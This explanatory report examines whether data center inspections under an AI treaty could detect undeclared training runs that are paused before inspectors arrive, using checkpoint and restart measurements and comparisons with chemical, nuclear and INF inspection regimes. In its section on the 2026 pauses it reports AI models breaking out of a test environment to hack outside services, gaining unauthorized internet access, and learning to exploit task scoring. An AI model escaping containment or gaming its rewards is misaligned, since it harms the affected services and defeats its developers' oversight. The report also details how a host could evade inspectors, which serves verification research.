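# On-site inspections of data centers and AI training runs that can pause

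## What a data center inspection would have to prove

On-site inspection of data centers is a proposed way to check whether states and companies are keeping to an agreement that limits AI training. Inspectors from another state or an international body would enter the data centers, examine the computers and compare what they find with what the owner has reported. The idea comes from arms control, where inspectors already visit nuclear and chemical plants.

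A training run can be hard to detect through inspections because its operator can save its state, stop it and restart it later, on the same machines or on others. Inspectors who arrive after the stop may find the chips idle or running something harmless. Whether a visit could still expose the run depends on how much notice the owner gets, what traces the run leaves, how often inspectors come and how the machines are monitored between visits.

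### What a large training run consists of

A training run is a continuous computation that produces or improves an AI model, using many linked chips for weeks or months. The model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts in small steps until the model performs well. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is a working paper on how states could check each other's compliance. It defines large-scale use of computing power as thousands of AI chips running for multiple months, and deliberately excludes smaller activities from oversight.

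The chips sit in racks of servers. One chip would take far too long to do the work, so the operator divides the model and the data among thousands of them, and the chips exchange intermediate results many times a minute. This requires a fast network inside the building, much denser than a data center needs for hosting websites. Storage systems hold the training data and the saved copies of the model. The chips also need a lot of power. Ten thousand of them, at about one kilowatt each, draw about ten megawatts before cooling, and nearly all of it leaves the building as heat.

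A checkpoint is a saved copy of everything a training run needs to continue from that point. Operators routinely save checkpoints because hardware fails during long runs, so the ability to pause a run is normal and is not a sign of bad intent.

### The rule that inspectors would enforce

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) surveys ten methods for detecting unauthorized data centers and unauthorized training runs. A data center might be unauthorized because it exceeds an agreed limit on computing capacity or networking, and a training run because it is unlicensed or exceeds a compute threshold.

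Such thresholds count floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations that chips perform during training. Wasil and colleagues put the most powerful systems of 2024 at about 10²⁵ FLOP. A run's total is the number of chips times the useful operations each chip performs per second times the running time in seconds. For example, a run on ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second (a round figure for illustration) passes 10²⁵ FLOP after about 29 days and reaches roughly 3.5 × 10²⁵ after 100 days.

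The threshold applies to the total operations a run performs over time, so inspectors cannot tell whether a run has crossed it from what they see in the building at a single moment. If an operator stops a run for two days and then resumes it, the operations from before the stop still count towards the limit. An operator who has already exceeded the limit is still in violation during a pause, but the violation is harder to see.

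The rule considered here bans undeclared training runs above a compute threshold. The host is the state or company whose site the inspectors visit, and the verifier is the state or international body that checks compliance. A declared site is a data center that the host has reported under the agreement.

Baker and colleagues write that the verifier has to check that declared uses of large-scale computing obey the rules, that the host has accounted for all use of the known data centers, and that nobody keeps hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips. A run that pauses before a visit to a declared site is a case of unaccounted use, because the verifier knows about the building but has a false account of what happened in it. Baker and colleagues also point out that it is a separate question whether a limit on operations reduces the danger that worries the parties. Inspectors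 cannot answer that question.

### The diplomatic position

No AI agreement with inspection rights is in force. Such an agreement would mean little without the United States and China, which have so far agreed mainly to talk. They held a first dialogue on AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry statement in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). At their Washington summit later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue, with the next meeting due by November, and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. The channel would not give anyone the right to enter a data center, and Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other.

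Trump's remarks after the summit make inspections look less likely. He told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that, because it led by at least a year, he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He was speaking about integration with China in general, but allowing foreign inspectors into American data centers would also be a form of opening up.

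Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from the talks contains this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding covers the use of AI by armed forces and places no limit on training.

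The dialogue proper was due to follow on 27 November. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (United Daily News) reported that date as confirmed in its article *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is not clear whether the session went ahead or what it produced. Expectations were modest. Bessent had spoken of exchanging best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

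In the meantime the United States relies on export controls. On 16 November its Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centers abroad. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how buyers use exported chips, it might be able to replace bans on whole countries with narrower rules. That would give a host a commercial reason to admit inspectors, though neither government has offered to exchange inspections for narrower rules in the talks made public so far.

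### Kinds of visit

Inspections can follow three patterns. A scheduled inspection takes place on a date the host knows well in advance. In a random inspection, the verifier picks the date or site by lot and gives little or no notice. In a challenge inspection, a party with a specific suspicion requests a short-notice visit to a named site, whether or not that site has been declared. The best-known version is in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

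For a training run that can pause, the important difference between types of inspection is how much warning they give. The warning time starts when the host learns which site the inspectors will visit and ends when they can examine the machines, so it includes delays at the border or the gate. A scheduled inspection gives so much warning that only a careless host would still have a forbidden run on the chips when the inspectors entered. Random selection keeps the host from knowing the date, but the host can prepare to stop on any day. Challenge inspections can reach undeclared sites, but only if someone first suspects the right building.

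### Three questions for the inspectors

Inspectors might try to establish whether a training run is under way, whether one took place at the site earlier, or whether the site could host one. Each question requires different evidence, and a pause affects each differently.

To prove that a run is under way, inspectors have to show that the chips are working and that the work is training. Power draw and heat are good evidence of activity, but chips that serve a finished model to customers also use power and produce heat. Proof of training would not prove a violation, because the host may have declared the run or may be training something well below the threshold. Inspectors would also need to identify the run and find out how many operations it has used. Once the host stops the run, its power draw and network traffic stop too, and the host can make the building look normal by running permitted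 work on the same chips.

Evidence of a training run can survive after the run stops. Files, logs, electricity records and staff memories may remain, and the host has to remove or explain them. The trace detection probability is the chance that one inspection finds evidence of a run that has already been halted or moved. Wasil and colleagues expect that data center inspections will probably need chips with activity logs to detect unauthorized runs. They also describe inspections of AI developers in which inspectors interview staff, audit documents and training transcripts, and possibly review code, none of which requires the run to be active that day.

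The easiest thing for inspectors to establish is whether the site could host a large training run. They can count chips, trace the network and examine the power supply. Pausing a run doesn't change this evidence, and no host could secretly remove ten thousand chips and their cabling at a few hours' notice. But capacity proves very little under a rule about training runs, because a large commercial AI data center will usually have enough of it for legal reasons. If an agreement instead capped the size or networking of data centers, inspectors could establish a breach even with every machine switched off. Negotiators who worry about pausing therefore have a reason to prefer limits on hardware, although such limits would also burden hosts that don't intend to train anything forbidden.

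### The case against inspections

In an illustrative case, a host spends 100 days training a one-trillion-parameter model at a declared site without declaring the run. The inspection rate, which is the average number of inspections a site receives in a given period, is one every 30 days. If the verifier spaces the inspections evenly, three or four fall within the run. If it picks the dates at random, the average is 3.3, but the number varies from run to run.

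Wasil and colleagues want verification to give warning that is both early and reliable, where early means before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage. In this case, proof on day 95 would come too late to prevent most of the training, however solid it was. A sceptic would say that the inspectors will not get even that far, and can argue from five premises:

1. A run can stop within the warning time. The stopping time runs from the decision to halt until the chips no longer work on the run and the operator has saved its state. If it is shorter than the warning time, inspectors never see the run in progress.
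2. What remains, on the site or elsewhere, does not give the run away. The host can remove or explain the leftovers, or continue the run at a place the inspectors do not visit.
3. More visits therefore add little chance of detection.
4. Pausing costs the violator little, so that inspections do not deter the run by making it slow or expensive.
5. Nothing trustworthy records what the machines did between visits.

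If all five hold, a host that is prepared to pause has little to fear from inspectors, whatever the treaty permits them to do on arrival. If only some hold, the argument is weaker. A host that can stop quickly can keep inspectors from seeing the run, but they might still find traces of it afterwards. The claim about additional visits depends heavily on the probability of detecting those traces. If it is practically zero, ten visits are no better than one, but even a modest chance per visit adds up over three or four visits, and much more over a year of repeated runs.

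The delay that inspections cause matters even if inspectors never find anything. Three interruptions of one day each would lengthen a 100-day run by 3 percent, which a determined violator could easily accept. Three interruptions of ten days each would lengthen it by 30 percent, which might make cheating unattractive in a close race between developers.

A host that pauses a training run during an inspection is relying on there being no record of the site's activity between visits, and this is the condition the verifier has most power to change. An unbroken, trustworthy record of what happened at a site between visits is called continuity of knowledge. If a meter that the host cannot falsify has registered 29 days of full-power operation since the last inspection, stopping the run on the thirtieth day does not help the host much, because it must still explain the previous 29.

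Baker and colleagues are most hopeful about sources of this sort. They describe six approaches: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors for quantities such as power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. None of the six is a periodic visit to look at the machines. They expect that states could probably get around the technical approaches until research and development has advanced substantially. Whistleblower programs and interviews could start sooner, but their value depends on how many people know about the run, how loyal those people are to the host, and how well they can lie.

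## How fast a training run can stop and start again

The first premise of the case against inspections is that a run can stop within the warning time. Most of the stopping time goes into saving a checkpoint, so the premise depends on how large the checkpoint is and how fast the host can write it. Even a brief pause also delays training by at least the time it takes to restart. AI developers have measured save and restart times because hardware failures regularly force them to restart.

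### What a checkpoint contains

*ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that the Chinese technology company ByteDance uses to save and load checkpoints. Nearly all of a checkpoint's volume comes from the weights, which are the current values of the model's parameters, and the optimizer state. The optimizer is the procedure that decides how far to move each parameter at each training step, and its state contains the running averages of earlier corrections that it uses to do this. An operator who restored the weights without these averages could continue training, but the run would behave differently for a while.

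To resume, the run also needs its position in the training data, so that it neither repeats nor skips material. It needs the state of its random-number generators, so that it makes the same random choices it would have made without the stop. Finally, it needs a step counter and the schedule for the size of the corrections. If the run has all of this, a pause need not affect the model. When ByteDance resumed training a model with 175 billion parameters on an unchanged layout of machines, the measured training error before and after the stop matched exactly.

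The size of a checkpoint is approximately the number of parameters times the bytes stored for each:

size = parameters × bytes per parameter

In mixed-precision training, which is common, the chips calculate with 2-byte versions of the weights while the optimizer keeps a more exact 4-byte copy. Adam, a widely used optimizer, also keeps two running averages of 4 bytes each, bringing the total to 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14 bytes per parameter. The optimizer's 12 bytes are six times the 2 bytes used for the weights, the same ratio given in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

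The illustrative model with one trillion parameters would therefore need a checkpoint of 10¹² × 14 bytes, or 14 terabytes (TB). Ten thousand chips would each write 1.4 gigabytes. A storage system that can write 1 TB per second would save the whole checkpoint in 14 seconds.

That speed is modest for a large cluster. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a family of its language models, gives the company's storage speed as 2 TB per second sustained and 7 TB per second at peak. ByteDance reports 10 TB per second. Real saves take longer than checkpoint size divided by storage speed would suggest. A model with 70 billion parameters has a checkpoint of about 1 TB, which ByteDance's storage should absorb in a tenth of a second, but in the ByteCheckpoint tests, Wan and colleagues measured 25 seconds for a full save of such a model on 4,800 chips. The weights and optimizer state alone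 took 9 seconds. Saving the position in the data accounted for most of the rest, because only some of the machines hold that information and they tend to finish last.

### Saving without stopping

In synchronous checkpointing, the chips stop training, write the checkpoint and then resume. This is the simplest and slowest method. A synchronous save of a 256-billion-parameter model on 16,384 chips, using a common training program called Megatron, paused training for 13 seconds.

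Asynchronous checkpointing shortens the interruption. The chips copy their state into their servers' ordinary memory and resume training at once, while the servers send the copy to storage. In the ByteCheckpoint test on 4,800 chips, training halted for less than half a second, although the full save took 25 seconds.

An in-memory checkpoint keeps the run's saved state in the servers' memory, with duplicates on other servers in case one breaks. ByteRobust, the system that Wan, Liu and colleagues describe, saves the state this way after every training step. On 16,384 chips, each save held up training for 0.02 seconds and slowed the run by less than 1 percent. These copies are lost if the servers lose power or need the memory for other work, so a host planning to stop for days would still want a copy on disk.

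These methods determine how much work an abrupt stop destroys. If an operator cuts off the run, it loses only the work done since the last complete save. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), which describes a cluster of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives a typical saving interval of five minutes, so a sudden stop there loses at most five minutes of training. Longer intervals make the loss less predictable. *PHOENIX* (2026) simulated failures in a small run that saved its state only about every three hours. One failure came 18 steps after a save and another came 2,366 steps after one. At 2.08 seconds per step, the first would have destroyed 37 seconds of work and the second 82 minutes.

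A planned stop avoids even this loss, because the operator can order a last save before halting the chips.

### Why developers already restart so often

The chips in a large training run work in lockstep, so if one fails, the whole job can have to restart. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on up to 16,384 chips. Over 54 days of that run, it recorded 466 interruptions, an average of one every 2.8 hours. Of these, 47 were planned, for maintenance or operators' changes. The other 419 were unexpected, and Meta confirmed or suspected a hardware fault in about 78 percent of them. Staff had to intervene substantially only three times, and automated systems handled the rest.

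Even so, the run spent more than 90 percent of the elapsed time on useful training. The other 10 percent, at most, of the 54 days is about 130 hours, so each of the 466 interruptions took up roughly 17 minutes at most, on average. That figure includes finding the fault, repeating lost work and restarting, as well as the time the chips spent waiting for routine saves, so the restart alone must have been shorter.

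Failures become more frequent as clusters grow. *TrainMover* (2024) gives an average of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 chips and 2.7 hours for one on 16,000. In the production data behind *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), a failure occurs every 18 minutes. If each recovery stalled the run for 10 minutes, only 44 percent of the time would remain for training. A developer at that scale has to shorten its restarts whether or not anyone inspects it, and every improvement also reduces the training time lost to a deliberate pause.

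More recently, ByteDance's ByteRobust system kept a three-month job on 9,600 chips productive for up to 97 percent of the time. Across the company's training jobs over three months, Wan and colleagues counted 9,582 restarts that staff ordered to change code or data rather than to recover from a fault. These made up about 17 percent of all recorded incidents. A host with an operation like this would need no special equipment to pause for inspectors, and its engineers would already have plenty of practice at stopping and restarting runs.

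### Where the time goes in a restart

Restarting takes longer than stopping because several stages must happen in sequence. The cluster's scheduling software first assigns machines to the job and sets up the programs on them. On the 100,000-chip system, releasing all the chips and requesting them again could take up to five minutes. In ByteRobust's tests, this kind of full restart took 454 seconds with 2,048 chips and 768 seconds with 16,384.

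The chips then have to rebuild the connections they use to exchange results. On the 100,000-chip system, this took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000. But *FFTrainer* (2025) cites a case where this took 1,000 seconds with only 2,048 chips, so the quality of the communication software can matter more than the size of the cluster.

*FFTrainer* describes a recovery process in which each machine can load its share of the checkpoint only once the network works again, which adds tens of seconds. The machines then refill their queues of training data, and the first steps may be slower than normal.

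Recovery from a failure includes two delays that a planned pause avoids. The software first has to detect the fault, which may mean waiting until a stalled message times out. Then the run has to repeat the work done since the last save. In *Leto* (2026), a recovery that used in-memory checkpoints and standby machines took 88 seconds, 53 of which were spent repeating lost work. Published recovery times therefore tend to overstate how long a restart after a planned pause would take, provided the machines are still available.

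Storage can also be the bottleneck. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 55 days of training on a cluster of 504 chips, far smaller than those of the largest developers. Loading the checkpoint and the training data took 33 minutes on average. The storage system was delivering only about a fifth of its maximum reading speed, so faster hardware alone would probably not have solved the problem.

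| What was timed | Chips | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full save, 70-billion-parameter model | 4,800 | 25 seconds | ByteCheckpoint tests, Wan and colleagues |
| Loading that checkpoint on the same number of chips | 4,800 | 84 seconds | ByteCheckpoint tests, Wan and colleagues |
| Loading a checkpoint saved on half as many chips | 4,800 | 401 seconds | ByteCheckpoint tests, Wan and colleagues |
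| Restart with all machines reassigned | 16,384 | 768 seconds | ByteRobust tests, Wan and colleagues |
| Restart with machines and software left in place | 16,384 | 65 seconds | ByteRobust tests, Wan and colleagues |
| Ordinary restart from a checkpoint, excluding lost work | 64 servers | 150 seconds | *PHOENIX* |
| Loading checkpoint and data at start-up | 504-chip cluster | 33 minutes on average | *From Detection to Recovery* |

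The 65-second restart is the closest match to a deliberate pause, because ByteDance measured it when staff stopped a job to change its code. But a restart that fast depends on leaving the job's software environment on the machines. A host that ran permitted work on the same chips during a visit might have to set up the environment again, which would bring its restart time closer to the 768 seconds.

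Some of the fastest recovery methods would help such a host even less. In December 2025 Amazon's cloud business, AWS, began offering a method called checkpointless training. When a machine fails, its replacement copies the current state of the model from healthy machines, so the job does not have to return to an earlier checkpoint. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod now supports checkpointless training* (2025) reports recovery in minutes, where the older procedure could take hours. Viswanathan, in *Checkpointless training on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod*, gives less than two minutes, compared with 15 to 30 minutes or more for conventional recovery. These are the seller's own figures, and AWS bases its claim of an 80 percent cut in downtime on internal studies that used between 16 and somewhat over 2,000 chips. AWS also reports that Amazon trained its latest Nova models with the method on tens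 of thousands of chips. The method needs healthy machines that still hold the model, so a host that halts the entire run and clears the chips still has to load a checkpoint.

### Reinforcement learning

Most of these measurements come from pretraining, in which the model learns from a fixed body of data and each step takes seconds. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, the system scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. An attempt may involve writing and running programs in an isolated computing environment, and can last hours.

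A checkpoint taken in the middle of this process still saves the weights and the optimizer state, but it does not automatically save attempts in progress, each of which includes the text the model has produced so far and the state of the environment it is working in. If every attempt takes four hours and their start times are evenly spread, an abrupt stop loses two hours of work per attempt on average. Waiting for all of them to finish takes up to four hours, and more and more chips sit idle towards the end. The operator could instead save each attempt together with its environment, but this requires additional engineering, and some environments depend on outside services that will have changed by the time the run resumes.

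This gives inspectors only a limited advantage, because a host in a hurry can abandon the unfinished attempts and start them again later. The host loses some hours of computing but keeps everything the model has already learned. Long tasks therefore mainly increase the amount of computing lost in a quick stop, and the minimum stopping time remains close to that of pretraining.

### The pauses of 2026

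In 2026 the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic both halted parts of their training for safety reasons. The first halt came after OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes several restrictions with different scopes. Immediately after the incident, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever a job could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited form of code execution, then reviewed each workload before letting it resume.

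OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, but it never stopped all training, and smaller runs and evaluations continued. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), other research and work on customer products also continued.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post about preparing to release its Astra model, adds that the large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. OpenAI described the large run as "planned" in the August post, but wrote in September that it had "restarted" a run "that was previously paused", so it is unclear whether the company resumed a half-finished run or began one that it had postponed.

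In September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. Reinforcement learning and the internal use of frontier models resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

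Anthropic's measures were also selective. The company wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. An environment is a set of tasks and the software in which the model attempts them. The pause applied to unreleased models. By the end of August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review and others for an improved monitoring system. A month-long freeze in April only stopped staff from changing the environments used in production.

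The clearest example of a return to an earlier checkpoint is from February, when Anthropic saw signs that its Mythos Preview model was learning to exploit flaws in how its tasks were scored. Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning, went back to a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared, changed the environments and resumed training. It later released the model to a limited group of users. Going back to a checkpoint like this disrupts a run more than a pause does, because a pause keeps all the work done so far.

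These cases show that frontier reinforcement learning can stop for days or weeks and then resume, but neither company published how many minutes or hours it took to stop or restart. The length of the pauses reflects the time spent reviewing and securing the systems, and it includes an unknown technical delay in restarting.

### A range for stopping and for restarting

One to five minutes is a reasonable estimate of how long a large pretraining run on a well-built cluster takes to stop. ByteDance's 25-second save supports the lower end. Its older system took an average of 200 seconds to save a 175-billion-parameter model on 4,096 chips, which suggests the upper end. At the same writing speed, a one-trillion-parameter checkpoint would take about 19 minutes, so half an hour is a fair allowance for a host with slow storage. A host willing to lose the work since its last save can stop in seconds.

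Stopping could take longer if an operator waits for long reinforcement learning tasks to finish, or if a fault spoils the last save and it has to be repeated. Power limits could also slow the stop. Meta found that starting or stopping a whole training job could change its data center's power consumption by tens of megawatts at once, which strained the grid. A site with a weak grid connection may have to reduce its load gradually, which would probably add minutes, although the host could instead keep the chips busy with other work.

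Deciding to stop a run uses up warning time, even though it happens before the stopping time begins. OpenAI's rule for serious security alerts gives an idea of the delay at a company that has prepared for emergencies. Its teams are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. A host without a standing instruction could easily take longer to make the decision than to carry it out.

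A reasonable estimate for restarting a run on roughly ten thousand chips is 10 to 30 minutes. Wan and colleagues observed that recovery at this scale often takes more than 10 minutes, and the average for Llama 3 was under 17 minutes. A host may need only a few minutes if it has left the machines and software in place, or an hour if its storage performs like that of the 504-chip cluster.

A restart takes longer if the number of chips has changed, because the software has to divide the checkpoint differently. ByteDance's older tools needed about 31 minutes for this on average, while ByteCheckpoint does it during loading, within two to seven minutes in tests on thousands of chips. Being able to restart on a different number of chips also helps a host that wants to continue the run at another site. On a shared cluster, the host may have to wait for other users, a delay it would avoid if it owned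 the data center and controlled the queue. The cluster used in the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) was opened to other users during the project, and after that each new job had to queue until enough machines were free. The report gives no typical waiting time.

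## How much warning inspections give

A large pretraining run on a well-built cluster can stop in one to five minutes. To find it running, inspectors would have to reach the machines within minutes of the host learning they were coming. Existing inspection regimes give the host from about two hours to more than five days of warning.

### Formal notice and actual warning

A treaty's notice period is the minimum time between the official announcement of an inspection and the inspectors' arrival at an agreed place. The warning time can start before the announcement, and it ends only when inspectors can examine the machines, which may be after they arrive.

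A host may hear of a visit before the official announcement. The inspectorate has to assemble a team, book travel and ship equipment, and word of any of these steps can leak. A visa application would clearly alert the host. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests reduces that risk. According to *On-Site Inspections*, a US analysis of the treaty's inspection rules, states must issue multiple-entry visas to the inspectors they have accepted, so a team doesn't have to apply before every trip.

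Inspectors may also wait hours between arriving in the country and seeing the machines. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enter through an airport or border crossing that the host state has designated, and officials there may check their equipment. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the journey to the site may take up to 12 hours. When the inspectors arrive, site staff may spend up to three hours briefing them on the layout, the work done there and the safety rules. Negotiations over which rooms and records the inspectors may see can add more delay.

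How much warning a site gets depends on whether the notice period ends when inspectors arrive at the point of entry or when they reach the site. For plants handling the most dangerous chemicals, the US rule *Notification, Duration and Frequency of Inspections*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, provides for 24 hours' notice of a routine visit, counted to the team's arrival at the point of entry. Travel adds 12 hours and briefing adds three, for a warning time of up to 39 hours. For the next category of chemicals, the notice is 48 hours, counted to the inspectors' arrival at the plant, so only the briefing adds to it.

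The official notice normally goes to the government, which passes it to the site. When nuclear inspectors request access to an American location, the Commerce Department notifies the site in writing as soon as possible, under *Section 784.4* of the Code of Federal Regulations. The site then prepares, with help from a government advance team if one is available, and identifies any military technology or national security information it needs to protect. Singapore's authorities visit a chemical plant before the inspectors do to help the operator get ready, according to Singapore Customs' *Notification Period*.

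These preparations protect legitimate secrets, but a host could use the same hours to hide a training run. If a company were training without its government's knowledge, the government could wait to notify the company until the inspectors arrived. That would leave the company very little time to hide the run, but it would not help if the government were taking part in the violation.

### The intervals in existing regimes

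The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemical weapons and close relatives with few peaceful uses, while industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities. Notice of an inspection is longest for the least dangerous plants, with 48 hours for Schedule 2 and 120 hours for Schedule 3 and for other chemical plants open to inspection. The Convention itself doesn't set a number of hours for Schedule 1.

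The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants. In states that have accepted its Additional Protocol, it can also request complementary access to look for undeclared nuclear material or resolve inconsistencies in a state's reports. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2024) gives the usual notice as at least 24 hours. The minimum falls to two hours if inspectors are already on the site for another inspection or to check the plant's design. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* adds that the agency may give even less notice in exceptional circumstances. The two-hour rule offers less surprise than it appears to, because the host may have known about the main visit for much longer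 and gets two hours' notice only of the particular building inspectors want to see.

Under the INF Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range land-based missiles, the inspecting side announced its arrival at least 16 hours ahead but did not name the site until at least four hours after landing. The host then had nine hours to bring the team to the gate, and the formalities there could take one more hour. The host therefore knew for at least 20 hours that an inspection was coming somewhere, but had at most ten hours to prepare the chosen site.

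Each figure below is the minimum notice plus the longest delays the rules allow. A host can get more warning if the inspectorate announces a visit earlier than it must.

| Inspection | Formal notice | Warning time | What the timing is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 chemical plant, routine visit under US rules | 24 hours before arrival at the point of entry | Up to 39 hours | Checking small permitted quantities |
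| Schedule 2 chemical plant | 48 hours before arrival at the plant | Up to 51 hours | Keeping the date unpredictable while the plant prepares |
| Schedule 3 and other chemical plants | 120 hours before arrival at the plant | Up to 123 hours | Random checks on a large industry |
| IAEA complementary access | 24 hours | 24 hours, plus any delay at the site | Looking for undeclared nuclear material |
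| IAEA access to another building during a visit | 2 hours, or less in exceptional cases | 2 hours for that building | Following up questions before much can change |
| Centrifuge hall, unannounced access | None | About 2 hours | Arriving before the operator can undo a change |
| INF Treaty, short-notice visit | 16 hours before arrival, site not named | Up to 10 hours | Keeping missiles from leaving the site |
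| Test-ban treaty, on-site inspection | The treaty's Executive Council must first approve the visit | Travel alone may take 24 hours | Finding lasting evidence of an explosion |

The long notice periods for chemical plants are easier to understand given that inspectors there mostly check past activity. They compare production records with the plant's declarations and take samples to check for chemicals that should not be present. An inspection can therefore succeed even if the plant is making nothing that day.

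Inspectors looking for a nuclear test can also tolerate delay, because an underground explosion changes the rock and leaves radioactive material behind, and the host cannot reverse this by stopping work. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* requires points of entry from which a team can reach any inspection area within 24 hours. The inspection can then last 60 days, or up to 130 with an extension, and cover up to 1,000 square kilometres. The treaty is not yet in force, so no state has had to admit inspectors under these rules.

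The INF Treaty dealt with missiles, which a host could drive away, so it imposed a freeze. Within an hour of the time set for naming the site, the host had to stop missiles, launchers and their support equipment from leaving. The freeze lasted until the inspectors arrived. They could then guard the exits and search any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. The host still had several hours of warning, but the freeze limited what it could do in that time.

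All of these limits depend on the host's cooperation. In January 2023 the United States found Russia in breach of New START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, and accused it of refusing to facilitate inspections. Russia suspended its participation the following month, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet*. When a host refuses inspections, the other side learns nothing about the site, but it knows that something is wrong and can respond. A host that stops a training run and then admits inspectors on time gives no such signal.

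### Two hours outside a centrifuge hall

The inspection rule for centrifuge halls is based on how long a violator would need to hide the evidence. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas to separate the lighter form of uranium, which reactors and bombs need, from the heavier one. One centrifuge separates very little, so operators connect many of them with pipes into cascades. An operator licensed to make reactor fuel could rearrange those pipes to produce weapons material. Inspectors needed to see inside the halls to rule this out, but operators kept their centrifuge designs secret.

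In the early 1980s, six countries with an interest in centrifuge enrichment worked out a compromise in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project, called limited-frequency unannounced access. Inspectors may ask to enter a cascade hall without prior notice a limited number of times each year, and the operator has to admit them within about two hours. That gives staff enough time to cover sensitive equipment but not to restore altered pipework, which takes much longer.

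The same comparison can be made for a data center, but the result depends on what the agreement prohibits. If it limits how many chips a host may connect into one cluster, a breach is partly physical and takes time to hide. For example, a crew of twenty, each removing one cable a minute, would need more than eight hours to remove one network cable from each of ten thousand chips. Two-hour access could therefore be effective against that kind of breach. A larger crew would be faster, but more people would then know about the deception.

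The comparison does not hold if the host can divide the network by changing its switch settings, which may take only minutes and leaves the cables in place. Negotiators who wanted to rely on quick access would have to define the limit in terms of cables and equipment that inspectors can trace by hand.

For a rule against undeclared training runs, the relevant time is how long the host needs to stop a run, and every deadline in the table is much longer than that. Under a two-hour deadline, a host could stop the run in five minutes, spend half an hour starting a permitted job, and have that job running for almost an hour and a half before the inspectors entered.

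Even an inspection without notice would give the host some warning. Guards have to check the inspectors' identities at the gate, and the team then has to reach the machines, which could easily take 15 minutes in a large complex. An unprepared host might spend that time deciding what to do, but one that had planned the violation would have told its operators in advance to stop the run whenever inspectors appeared, which they could do in seconds if necessary. Inspectors stationed permanently on the site would have a better chance of catching the run, but that is a different kind of arrangement.

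Under every regime considered here, a prepared host would have time to stop a run before inspectors arrive, which is the first premise of the case against inspections. Shorter warning would still help, because removing the evidence of a run takes much longer than stopping it. In five days the host could go through logs, replace files and rehearse staff, but in two hours it would have to choose what to remove first.

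An AI agreement could also copy the freeze in the INF Treaty. Once the verifier named a site, the host would have to leave its jobs running and delete nothing. This would be harder to enforce than a freeze on missiles, because a satellite can photograph a missile on a truck, but nobody outside the building can see an operator deleting a file. A trusted power meter might record a sudden stop, but large runs often stop for innocent reasons. Meta's largest Llama 3 run was interrupted every 2.8 hours on average. If interruptions came at random at that rate, there would be about an even chance of at least one in any two-hour window. A run that stopped after the announcement and did not resume would look odd, since Meta's run lost at most about 17 minutes per interruption on average.

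### Declaring before the inspectors call

Nuclear inspectors developed another method, the short-notice random inspection, for plants that make reactor fuel. Much of the uranium that arrives at these plants leaves as finished fuel before the next visit, and keeping inspectors there to measure every item would be expensive. Inspectors instead measure a sample, and the operator has to describe each item before it knows whether anyone will check.

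*Short Notice Random Inspections* traces the idea to unannounced access at centrifuge plants. It describes such inspections at an American plant making fuel from low-enriched uranium. The IAEA was then also investigating the method for Canadian reactors that are refueled while running. Random visits were attractive because they might make inspections more effective and require fewer resources.

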